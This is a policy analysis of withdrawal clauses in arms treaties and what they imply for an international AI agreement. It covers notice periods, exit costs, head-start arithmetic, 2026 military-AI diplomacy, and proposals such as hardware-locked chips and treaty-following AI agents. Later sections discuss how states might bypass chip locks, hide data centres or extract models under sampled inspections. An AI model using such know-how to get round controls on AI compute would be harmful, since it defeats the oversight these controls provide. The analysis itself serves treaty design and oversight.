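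Whaling is the closest case in this research to an arms limit. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to a moratorium, which burdened whaling countries from the start. Canada left that year. Iceland left in 1992 and returned in 2002. Japan opposed the moratorium but stayed for 36 years, until 2018, and left only after many failed attempts to change the policy. But unlike with an arms limit, no country feared that its neighbours' whaling would threaten its security.

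### What leaving costs

If a government leaves a treaty, other governments may be less willing to sign the next one with it. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, tested this by comparing how the treaty's remaining members and countries that had never joined it cooperated with the leaver before and after the exit. If both groups had cooperated with the leaver at a similar rate before the exit, and only the members cooperated less afterward, the exit is the likely cause.

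The study covers 222 cases from 1945 to 2010 in which one state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty while the others stayed bound. Schmidt matched each remaining member with non-members that had similar trade, power and past dealings with the leaver, then counted how often each country ratified treaties that the leaver had already joined. Over seven years, members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer of these treaties than the comparison group's behaviour would predict. Non-members didn't react. As a check, Schmidt moved each exit two years earlier in the data and found no drop at the false date, so members had probably not begun to avoid the leaver's treaties before it left.

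A state that leaves a treaty loses some later cooperation from the other members, but not much. In Schmidt's worked example, a treaty's 25 members would normally have ratified 368 treaties alongside the leaver over seven years, but they ratify 339 after the exit, or little more than one fewer per member. A government that expects a weapon to win a war for it will not give up the weapon to avoid that loss.

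The figure could be too high or too low for arms agreements, because only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had many members, and exits from security and economic treaties also damaged cooperation on other subjects. A country that left a global AI agreement might therefore lose more than the average. States also mostly leave when they expect to lose little, so exits that would have lost them a great deal never took place and are missing from the data.

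Schmidt's main case study is France, which in 1966 left the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces and told American troops to leave. President Lyndon Johnson ordered his officials not to retaliate, but senior Americans and West Germans still pressed France for larger concessions in later negotiations. France's allies joined fewer treaties with it until about 1970, and by 1972 they had returned to their old rate.

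Outsiders may even reward a state for leaving. Western-aligned countries outside NATO said almost nothing about the French decision, and the Soviet ambassador in Paris said his government would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty. If a large country left an AI agreement, non-members might offer it chips, electricity or data centres.

### A higher price or a shorter head start

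Negotiators can influence two of the quantities in the earlier exit model, the exit cost and the head start. The first row of the table is the original example, and the other rows change one or both of these quantities.

| Exit cost | Head start | Yearly gain above which a state leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 5.3 |
| 4 | 2 years | 6.4 |
| 2 | 1 year | 11 |
| 4 | 1 year | 13 |
| 2 | 6 months | about 22 |

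Doubling the exit cost raises the threshold by about a fifth, while halving the head start doubles the threshold. To raise the threshold to 11 through the exit cost alone, negotiators would have to increase that cost from 2 to 12.8. Shortening the head start has more effect because it both reduces what the leaver gains and brings forward the arms race that harms it. The exact numbers depend on the invented values, but whenever the prospect of an arms race provides most of the deterrent, helping the other members catch up strengthens a treaty more than adding to the leaver's embarrassment.

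A notice period has almost no effect by itself. If the leaver must wait a year and everybody else does nothing in the meantime, the gains from leaving and the arms race both start a year later. Only the damage to the leaver's reputation is immediate, so the threshold moves just from 5.3 to 5.4.

Requiring notice deters a state from withdrawing if the others use the time to prepare. If they need two years to field a response and start on the day of the announcement, a year's notice leaves the withdrawing state only one year ahead, and the threshold rises to 11. If they spend half of that year arguing about what to do, the threshold rises only to about 7.2. If the treaty bans developing a weapon as well as fielding it, notice deters withdrawal only if the treaty also lets the remaining states start preparing once notice is given.

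The calculation also assumes that the withdrawing state obeys the limits until its notice expires. If it has already done a year's work in secret, it is two years ahead again and the threshold falls back to 5.3. A state planning to leave has a strong incentive to do that work before giving notice. Inspectors therefore need full access both before and during the notice period, and a long notice period without inspections may give the other members a false sense of safety.

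### Japan's two years

The Washington Naval Treaty had a minimum term of about 14 years, and a party leaving after that had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934. According to Finke, one party's notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japan therefore gained no legal head start, because the British and American navies would be freed from the limits at the same time.

The other powers used the time fairly well, and signed the 1936 treaty with its escalator clauses before the old limits lapsed. Their response fits a second study of treaty records, in which Schmidt argues that a withdrawal pushes the remaining members to reform that treaty, while the damaged relations slow reform of other treaties.

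Warships are also close to the best case for a notice period, because they take years to build in yards that spies can watch. Yet Japan did not change its mind during the two years, and the other members knew when its limits would end but not what it would build afterwards. In 1938 it refused to reveal the size of its new battleships. If all reporting ends with the notice period, the remaining members have to prepare for a threat they can't measure. Negotiators could require a departing state to keep declaring its main programmes for a few years after it leaves, although a state that had just rejected the limits might reject that duty too.

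### North Korea's reasons

Helfer finds that the great majority of treaties let a state leave without explaining itself. Arms control treaties are an exception. A state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give the Security Council a statement of the extraordinary events behind its decision. Other governments can then answer the complaint or put pressure on the state during the three months' notice.

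North Korea has gone through this procedure twice. It announced its withdrawal in 1993 but reversed the decision before the notice period ended. For a while, the notice period worked as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say it can, by giving the parties time to talk a state out of leaving. In 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal again and did not reverse the decision, and it now has nuclear weapons.

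The reasons North Korea gave for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 show how little a duty to explain withdrawal can achieve. According to Finke, it cited hostile American policy and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that members comply with the treaty. North Korea thus presented the agency's work as part of the emergency that justified leaving. Under an AI agreement, a government caught with a secret data centre could likewise describe the inspectors' report as an attack on its security.

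Many parties' refusal to recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty has some value, because it denies North Korea a clean legal break and gives others grounds for sanctions. The United States still treats North Korea as a violator of the treaty. No other party has withdrawn since, although North Korea's experience may have had little to do with that, because most members do not want nuclear weapons.

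The Security Council would be even less able to restrain the states that matter most for AI. The United States and China are both permanent members, so if either left an AI agreement, it could veto any Council decision against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, tries to avoid this problem by giving the five permanent members seats on a separate council of 15. That council decides by majority when it can't reach consensus, so no member could block a decision alone. It is hard to imagine the permanent members giving up a veto they have guarded in every other security question, but the draft is at least right that the state most worth restraining shouldn't judge its own case.

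### Leaving in the middle of a war

Weapons are most attractive during a war, so several treaties prevent a state from withdrawing in the middle of one. Withdrawal from the Geneva Conventions of 1949 normally takes effect after a year, but a state that is in a conflict when it gives notice stays bound until peace has been concluded and the people the conventions protect have been released and sent home. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months' notice and has a similar wartime rule, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

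The Ottawa convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, combines this device with a duty to explain. A state that leaves must give "a full explanation of the reasons motivating this withdrawal", and its withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war. The ban was not pre-emptive, since landmines were in wide use when states accepted it, but its exit terms have now been tested, unlike those of the blinding laser ban. Some members withdrew in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine, which was fighting Russia and so could not have been released by withdrawing, suspended the convention.

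The bar on wartime withdrawal can lead states to leave while they are still at peace. A government that expects an invasion knows it will lose the right to leave once the fighting starts, so it has reason to go early, before it is sure it needs the weapon. Without the bar, it might have stayed in and waited. This is especially true of neighbours of an aggressive state, and their departure weakens the rule for everyone else.

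Ukraine's choice also shows that a bar on withdrawal doesn't help much if a state can gain the same freedom by suspending the treaty, as Russia did with New START. Negotiators could explicitly forbid suspension, but a state fighting for survival is unlikely to choose its weapons according to a treaty clause. The bar may still make such a state hesitate, because it would have to act without clear legal justification and explain itself to the allies who supply it with arms.

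Bars on wartime withdrawal are probably strongest where each side holds something the other wants protected. An army that mistreats its prisoners puts its own captured soldiers at risk, which supports the Geneva Conventions whatever the exit clause requires. A protocol on autonomous weapons would have much less of this support, because if one side stopped using human operators, the other would gain nothing by keeping its own.

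### Giving things back

Members of an agreement often receive something in exchange for their restraint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology, and an AI agreement could offer chips, shared computing centres or the use of a jointly built model. A clause requiring states to return these things when they withdraw could give them more to lose by leaving and shorten their head start, since they would have less to build on.

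A country that withdraws can't return every benefit it received. An engineer who has spent five years in a joint laboratory will remember how it works, and a government can copy a model's files before it hands over the originals. Chips are easier to recover because somebody can count and remove them.

Who holds the assets when a dispute begins matters even more, because a penalty is easier to enforce when it doesn't have to be collected from the departing state. In the exit model, a state that would forfeit assets worth 10.8 held in another country would face an exit cost of 12.8, which protects an agreement as well as halving the head start does. If the same assets were on its own soil, the forfeiture clause would add only as much to the exit cost as the other members could actually take. Great powers have so far shown no sign of wanting to keep their best computers abroad.

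Helfer notes one treaty that in practice rules out unilateral exit. Under a 1934 agreement, Cuba's lease of Guantánamo Bay to the United States continues until both countries agree to change it or the United States abandons the naval station. This provision has lasted because the United States, the stronger party, wants it and already holds the base, whereas an AI agreement would need to bind the stronger parties.

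### Penalties agreed in advance

If the members agree on sanctions beforehand, a government considering withdrawal can see what penalty it would face, and friendly governments find it harder to excuse its exit. But Helfer observes that few treaties outside trade can credibly threaten a penalty. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so each would rather leave it to the others. Schmidt expects this reluctance to be weaker after an exit from a security or economic treaty, because the exit harms the remaining members directly and gives them their own reasons to retaliate.

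How long the penalty lasts matters as much as its size. Suppose sanctions cost the leaver 0.5 a year. If it expects them to last forever, their total cost is 5 in today's terms, and the threshold in the model rises from 5.3 to about 7.9. If it expects the others to lose interest after two years, the threshold rises only to 5.8. France was back on normal terms with its allies about six years after its exit, and governments usually welcome returning members to international organisations readily. A leaver could reasonably hope for the same even if the sanctions were called automatic, since the governments that apply them could also vote to lift them.

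### Four months or twelve

The two most specific proposals for leaving an AI agreement differ on the purpose of the notice period. Finke's proposal would let a state leave four months after giving notice. The draft treaty against superintelligence requires twelve months' notice, and *If Anyone Builds It* attaches conditions to withdrawal that none of the earlier arms agreements discussed here had.

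| | Finke's limit on training | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| Use of the notice period | Members keep pace with an outsider | Inspectors make sure that the leaver can't build dangerous AI |
| What the leaver gives up | Nothing specified | Large groups of AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment |
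| Position after leaving | Free of the limit | Still open to enforcement |

Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The four-month notice period matches the fastest build so far, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the agreement by the time the outsider could start training. The fastest announced plan for a very large site, drawing about a gigawatt, allows 12 months. Four months is also short compared with other international agreements. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed the notice periods of 86 agreements, and by Finke's calculation about seven in ten were longer.

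The scenario may be too pessimistic about outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to reach the current frontier. If that is right, and if the members track where chips go, they could safely wait much longer than four months. Finke accepts that reliable monitoring of chips outside the agreement would weaken the case for such a short period.

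Finke's notice period also works less well against a member that leaves for its own advantage, and it favours members that are already strong. A country that already has large data centres running existing AI systems could prepare its data and software during the four months and start a forbidden training run as soon as the notice ended. A member without spare capacity would have to build it first, which takes at least four months and more likely a year.

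Unlike Japan's notice in 1934, one member's notice under an ordinary multilateral treaty doesn't release the others. Under Finke's terms, each would have to give its own. If the remaining members did so on the same day, the leaver would gain no legal lead, but if they waited two months, it would be free of the agreement two months before them. Each would therefore be wise to give notice at once and cancel it later if the crisis passed. As a result, a single announcement, perhaps intended as a bluff, could leave the whole agreement set to end in four months.

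Exits from international organisations have usually spread more slowly. Most are isolated, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are more likely to leave after a powerful state does. After Britain left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years. None of them feared being overtaken in the meantime. An AI agreement might work better if a great power's notice of withdrawal automatically started the notice period for every member, so that nobody had to race to file. It might also help if the members had to meet within weeks to look for a settlement.

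Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no capable state remained outside the agreement. A member could then leave only by breaking the agreement or persuading the others to end it. But a determined state could still walk out, as Indonesia did from the United Nations. Helfer notes that Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland quit UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, in the same way in the 1950s, and that its members then added a withdrawal clause at American urging. A lawful exit with a waiting period at least gives the other members warning.

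### Whether a state would sign the stricter treaty

The draft superintelligence treaty tries to prevent a withdrawing state from gaining a head start. During its last year as a member, the state must cooperate with an international agency until the agency can certify that the state is unable to train or run dangerous systems. It must hand over or destroy its equipment for making advanced chips and every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. After it leaves, the remaining members may still act against it if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence. A state that complied would have no head start, and so no military reason to leave.

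Once a strong coalition exists, most countries would give up little by accepting the exit article, because staying out is no better. The draft allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. A medium-sized country that never joined would have no more chips than one that joined and left, and it would have missed the benefits of membership in the meantime.

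The terms are hardest to accept for the United States and China. The coalition couldn't exist until both had joined, so nobody could deny them chips when they signed. The exit article would therefore take away access to chips that they were otherwise sure to have.

Stricter exit terms mean a government must be more confident that the danger is real before it signs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a treaty is worth 4 to a government if superintelligence really is too dangerous to build. If the danger turns out to be exaggerated, the government will want to leave, and it loses 1 under easy terms or 6 if it has to give up its chips. Under the easy terms, it signs if it thinks the danger is at least 20 per cent likely to be real. Under the stricter terms, that threshold rises to 60 per cent. In Helfer's terms, easy exit insures the government against having misjudged the danger.

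The comparison overstates the advantage of easy exit terms, because the other members can leave easily too. If that made the treaty worth only 1 instead of 4, the government would have to be 50 per cent sure before it signed, and the easy terms would lose most of their advantage. So a government that is already badly frightened might prefer the stricter treaty, as long as its rivals accept the same terms. A government that is only worried would probably refuse the stricter treaty and might accept something closer to Finke's.

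Other treaties suggest that negotiators tend to settle for agreements that are easier to leave. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* examines how hard governments make it to leave an agreement when they bargain with a rising state, and finds that agreements among many countries are more likely to be easy to leave than agreements between two. The superintelligence treaty would need to include almost every country and be the hardest of all to leave. Its drafters call the text an illustration and many of its numbers guesses, and say that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

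### Whether a strong state would obey it

If the United States and China sign anyway and one of them wants to leave ten years later, its government could follow the exit article, lose its chips and still face enforcement if the others suspect it of building superintelligence. Or it could announce that the treaty no longer binds it, keep the chips and face enforcement immediately. For a state that wants to build superintelligence, the lawful route is worse in almost every way. Helfer warns that states may simply violate a treaty if its exit terms are too onerous, and these terms would push a determined government towards open breach.

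The drafters argue that cooperating helps a withdrawing country avoid the enforcement measures. That gives the country good reason to comply if the measures are frightening enough. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans, controls on chip exports and, if necessary, disrupting the country's AI development. The United States and China acting together could probably carry out all of these against a country with few allies and a handful of data centres.

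They would have much less power against each other. The treaty requires members to move their chips to declared sites within 120 days of its entry into force, so the agency could know the address of every large data centre in the withdrawing country, but that country's police and army would control access to the sites. Removing the chips by force would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. The other members could refuse to sell it new chips, which would hurt more each year as its old ones fell behind, but a government that expected to build superintelligence within a year or two could ignore a shortage that was five years away.

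Negotiators could improve the odds a little by setting dates for the handover within the year of notice. The article sets none, so a departing member could appear to cooperate for eleven months without giving anything up, then refuse at the end. If it had to surrender a quarter of its chips in the first month, the other members would learn almost at once whether it meant to comply and would have most of a year left to respond. Hardware locks that let members switch off one another's chips would help more, if they worked, because they wouldn't depend on the departing member's cooperation.

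Without something like that, the exit article would mainly bind countries too weak to resist it. A great power that decided to leave would more likely do what Russia did with New START. It would first accuse the others of breaking the agreement, then declare its own obligations suspended, and it would keep its data centres running during the legal dispute over whether it had withdrawn.

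## How AI differs from the earlier weapons

It is probably too late for a pre-emptive agreement on some military uses of AI. The United States and Israel have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that repeats The Guardian's reporting. The Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) identifies two of the programs: Lavender, which helped Israel gather intelligence and pick targets in Gaza, and Anthropic's commercial model Claude, which the United States used in Iran.

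In Ukraine, people still control battlefield robots, though less closely than before. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but say a person will still decide whether to strike.

Military AI is also gaining official defenders. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. A command has officers and a budget, so a 2028 treaty on autonomous weapons would meet organised opposition in at least one major military.

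Other uses are still distant. No army relies on superintelligence, and none is known to let software decide on its own to launch nuclear weapons, so governments could still ban both early. Weapons that choose human targets without approval fall somewhere in between. Outsiders can't tell exactly where because, as the Turkish outlet Anews points out, public information often doesn't show how involved people were in a particular attack.

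### What governments have accepted

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty, but it excludes "matters relating to national defence". Governments that join it therefore accept no military limit that they could later abandon. Their other AI commitments cover armed forces but aren't binding.

| Undertaking | Form | What it asks of armed forces |
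|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding treaty | Nothing |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Political statement | People, not AI, decide on nuclear use |
| A Coruña summit commitment, February 2026 | Non-binding text | Human oversight, risk assessment, testing |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Talks and an alert channel | No limit on weapons |
| Trump–Xi understanding in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Oral | Human involvement in major operations |
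| CCW mandate, November 2026 | Two more years of expert work | Nothing yet |

The nuclear statement is the clearest of these promises, since it is easy to say what would break it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither government seems to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so they probably gave up nothing by making the promise.

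The Shenzhen understanding is broader and much vaguer. The day after Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but did not mention any specific limits on military systems.

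Nobody has explained whether a person must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, a general can keep the promise simply by ordering a thousand autonomous drones to launch. A state could abandon this kind of understanding without anyone being able to show it.

The two governments have also begun regular talks, which they agreed to at a summit in Beijing in May (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They held the first session in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and they have agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).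 None of this limits what either country may build. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

At the A Coruña summit, fewer than half of the countries present signed the commitment. The United States, which had signed earlier texts in the series, declined to sign this one, as did China. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because each would like responsible limits but fears that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit them.

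### One night in Geneva

The CCW conference ended two days after the Shenzhen meeting. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, and in October 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The CCW works by consensus, so these majorities could not decide the matter.

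Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from a treaty supporter's point of view. The majority first asked for negotiations on a protocol. By about two in the morning, it was asking only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which might not be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, the text said only that states would "elaborate" an instrument. The experts are due to recommend its legal form in 2028, and any party will be able to block a binding one.

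Russia led the resistance. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. But the United States did not want a binding treaty either. At an earlier meeting in September, American and Russian delegates had removed a draft requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. Russia, the United States, Israel and several others considered the demands for a protocol premature and excessive, according to Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»*.

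Other governments' positions only partly followed alliances. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which are all developing AI weapons, preferred a non-binding agreement. China, Iran and Ukraine supported a protocol or said they were open to one.

### Refusing now instead of leaving later

A pessimist could argue from this record that the great powers already see the military value of AI, and so decline to sign agreements that they would otherwise have signed and later abandoned. France and Germany similarly refused a new balloon ban in 1907, when they had airships, after accepting the first one in 1899, when they had no use for bombing from the air.

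The American record at the military AI summits fits this reading best, since the United States signed the early texts and refused the latest. But by then the government had changed, and the Trump administration opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, including civilian uses. It might have refused even if military AI had not advanced.

In another way, the refusals are evidence against the pessimists' view. If treaties on AI restrained nobody, Russia could have signed one and cheated, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Instead, its diplomats spent much of a night objecting to one verb. They may have expected a binding rule to harm Russia, for example by giving other states grounds for sanctions. They may also have had reasons unrelated to AI. Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept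 negotiations of any kind. Anews reports that procedural disputes even prevented the conference from reviewing the convention's existing rules.

Few countries have more to gain than Ukraine from drones that keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, yet Ukraine was open to a protocol. This suggests that usefulness alone doesn't explain why countries refuse one. But Ukraine and China both risked little by supporting a protocol, because Russia was likely to block the text anyway. Campaigners have suggested moving the talks to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. If that happens, votes on a specific text will be better evidence of what these governments would give up.

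### A technology without a date of arrival

Missile defence had milestones, such as the successful interceptor test of October 1999, though people disagree about which one mattered. Military AI has few, because armies adopt it step by step, and each step can be useful before the next one works.

A treaty can therefore lose its effect without any government deciding to leave. For example, a treaty might require an officer to approve every target. If an army strikes 1,000 targets in a day and each approval takes 20 minutes, it needs about 14 officers working round the clock. If each approval takes two minutes, two officers are enough. The army obeys the rule as written in both cases, and approvals can get shorter as officers get used to trusting the software. These figures don't show how carefully anyone checked the first day's targets in Iran, because planners probably chose many of them before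 the war began.

The Conversation calls this danger automation bias, in which oversight declines until people approve the machine's recommendations without checking them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on those recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. An army that did so would abandon the treaty without any identifiable date of departure.

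A ban on autonomous weapons would not stop companies from improving civilian AI, so a state could comply for ten years and still have excellent models ready to adapt for military use. Chlorine, too, was an ordinary industrial chemical in 1915, and German factories could supply it quickly, but civilian demand did not make it a much better weapon each year. As civilian AI improves, the temptation to leave an agreement can grow even if every defence ministry obeys the rules.

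A country can also leave an AI agreement very quickly, because the decisive part of the weapon is software. Two drones may have the same camera, processor and explosive charge, but only one may need permission to attack. An inspector might see no difference between them, and the army could remove the need for permission with an update. Between the world wars, by contrast, a navy that wanted forbidden battleships had to spend years building them.

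The lack of a clear date makes an agreement less likely to unravel, because nobody can foresee when it will end. But it also leaves governments with no obvious moment to renegotiate, so gradual evasion seems more likely than sudden collapse.

### Whether breaking a limit on AI would pay

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", propose hardware to support limits on the most capable AI systems and analyze the temptation to cheat. Each AI chip would have a security processor attached, inside a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or stop it from doing what an agreement forbids.

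Their model has two equally matched blocs. Either can break the agreement secretly, and once the other finds out, both race without limits. The value of keeping the agreement is 1. W is the value of winning the race, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and f is the chance that the first bloc to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Cheating doesn't pay if

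W(1 − p)f < 1

Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 and p at 10 per cent. The agreement then holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. The table gives the threshold for other values.

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Cheating pays if the first defector's chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 95% |
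| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Better monitoring can lower the first defector's chance of winning to about 50 per cent but not much further, because two equal rivals still face an even race if the cheating is caught at once. If winning is worth 3 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement fails however quickly inspectors detect cheating.

The value of winning, W, therefore matters a great deal, and it is also the number people know least about. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might set W between 2 and 10, while a state content with its current position would set it near 1. Trump's slogan about winning AI suggests a high figure, though it is poor evidence of how his government would weigh the risks.

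Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other people than to an AI system nobody controls. If losing to other people is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in their main example falls from 74 to about 68 per cent, because losing the race is less frightening.

The condition also assumes that a state trusts its rival to stay in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie call the situation a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating, but each would rather defect than be the only one to cooperate. If the first defector has a 60 per cent chance of winning, W is 1.5 and p is 10 per cent, then cheating first is worth 0.81 and being second is worth 0.54. A state should then stay unless it puts the chance of its rival cheating first above about 41 per cent. That allows for some mistrust, but a government that had found one secret data centre might put the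 chance higher, because it would not know how many others it had missed.

The same reasoning applies to joining. Aarne and Petrie argue that a leading country with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still accept a treaty. With the values in their main example, it would refuse, because racing would be worth 1.08, slightly more than the treaty. It would join if the chance of catastrophe were 20 per cent, or if the country behind offered it something extra. Bessent says the United States is ahead and must stay ahead, so the offer might have to be generous.

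### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of using the hardware. In a verification-only agreement, the chips report what they are doing but can still do forbidden work. If one state cheats, its rival soon joins the race, so the cheater's chance of winning stays near 50 per cent. But both sides own large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement ends, they can immediately use all of them for forbidden work, and the race may be faster and more dangerous than if they had never agreed. The danger of such a race also discourages cheating, so having these chips could make the agreement more or less stable.

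In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work. Neither state can cheat while the mechanism works, but if one finds a way round it, the other's chips stay locked. If such a bypass raised the first defector's chance of winning to 85 per cent, cheating would be worth about 1.15 with the same values for W and p, so a state that found one would use it. Under verification alone, with a 55 per cent chance of winning, cheating would be worth only 0.74.

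Locks therefore remove a temptation that every state always has, but create a larger one if someone discovers a flaw. A state that had to open the casings by hand could unlock its chips only gradually, which would give rivals time to notice. A software flaw might let it unlock thousands of chips almost at once. Fear of such a flaw could keep governments from signing, because their security would depend on a device that a rival might understand better than they did.

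Inspectors could test a random sample of new devices. If they tested one in every thousand and a state had doctored 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 5,000 doctored devices, the chance would rise to about 99 per cent. Sampling therefore works well against a state that wants a secret training cluster, which needs many chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model, and the sample would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

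The locks would need their own expiry clause. In one design, each major power helps approve the chips' rules, which lapse unless the powers renew them. If talks fail, every locked chip stops working, so a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everybody else's. Letting any one government extend the old rules would remove that threat, but a government could then agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the looser ones for its own data centres. Requiring several signatures makes this harder, but if only three powers have a vote, two of them can still force concessions from the third by threatening not to sign.

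### What sets the head start

How far ahead a defector gets depends on three lengths of time. Count from the day it starts preparing. Let B be the months it needs before it can begin forbidden work, D the months before its rival notices, and R the months the rival then needs to get ready. The head start is

D + R − B

The examples below use invented numbers, in months.

| Situation | B | D | R | Head start |
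|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both switch existing chips to forbidden work | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both have to build data centres | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Both have to build, but the defector hides its site until six months after it opens | 12 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| The defector unlocks its chips and the rival's stay locked | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| The defector has to build and the rival has chips ready | 12 | 3 | 1 | None; the rival is ready 8 months earlier |

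When both sides need the same time to prepare, the head start equals the time the breach stays hidden. In the earlier exit model, a three-month head start makes leaving worthwhile only if the technology is worth at least about 45 a year, while an 18-month head start lowers that threshold to about 7. A state can deter others from leaving by keeping some chips under inspection, ready for a response. But those chips would also let it leave the agreement quickly, and its rivals might not believe they were only for defence.

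Bessent said China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, and that the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy under licence was the H200, which is not the company's best. He was defending his government's export controls, so he had reason to stress the gap. If he is right, China would need longer than the United States to respond to a breach of an agreement, and the United States would have more to gain from leaving openly. That gain would shrink as Chinese manufacturers improved, which might lead some in Washington to argue for leaving soon.

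Theft can sharply shorten a head start. Training a leading model takes many chips and months of work, but the result is a set of files that a spy can copy. A rival that steals the files two months after the defector finishes training needs only enough chips to run the model. A government that expects its model to be stolen has less reason to break an agreement to build it. But theft would also help a weaker country evade a limit on training, since it could obtain a forbidden model without training one.

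This arithmetic assumes that the rival catches up. If the new systems speed up AI research, a state that is three months ahead may use them to extend its lead, and the rival's preparations may come too late. The exit model is then of little use in predicting the outcome, which depends on whether the lead is decisive. Aarne and Petrie try to represent this with a single number, f.

A country that left an agreement on autonomous weapons would usually gain only a short head start, because many armies already fly drones and could write similar software after seeing an enemy use it. That should make leaving less attractive in peacetime. It may do little to deter a country at war, because a commander may think a few weeks' advantage will break the enemy's line, as some German officers did before the gas attack at Ypres.

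### Agents that would refuse to break a treaty

Governments might also build their treaty commitments into the AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that states will use AI agents (systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision) for work such as intelligence analysis, logistics and cyber operations. States could design these agents to obey their owners except when an order would break a named treaty. Companies already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI advertises a military model, Defense Llama, whose training material included the laws of war.

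If the idea worked, it would ease Fearon's commitment problem, because the agents would refuse to help a president break a promise. Rivals would have to check how a state had built its agents but wouldn't need to watch everything the agents did, so they could verify compliance while learning fewer secrets. The article suggests that this could also make promises to share the benefits of AI more believable, since the state that gained most would have agents bound to carry out those promises.

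The weak point is that the government that promises to use such agents also controls them. It can retrain them, replace them, or give the forbidden task to people. Rivals would have to know that the state had no unrestricted agents anywhere, which would again require searching for secret data centres. Chips with a security processor might prove which model they were running, but the agreement would then depend on the chips rather than the agents.

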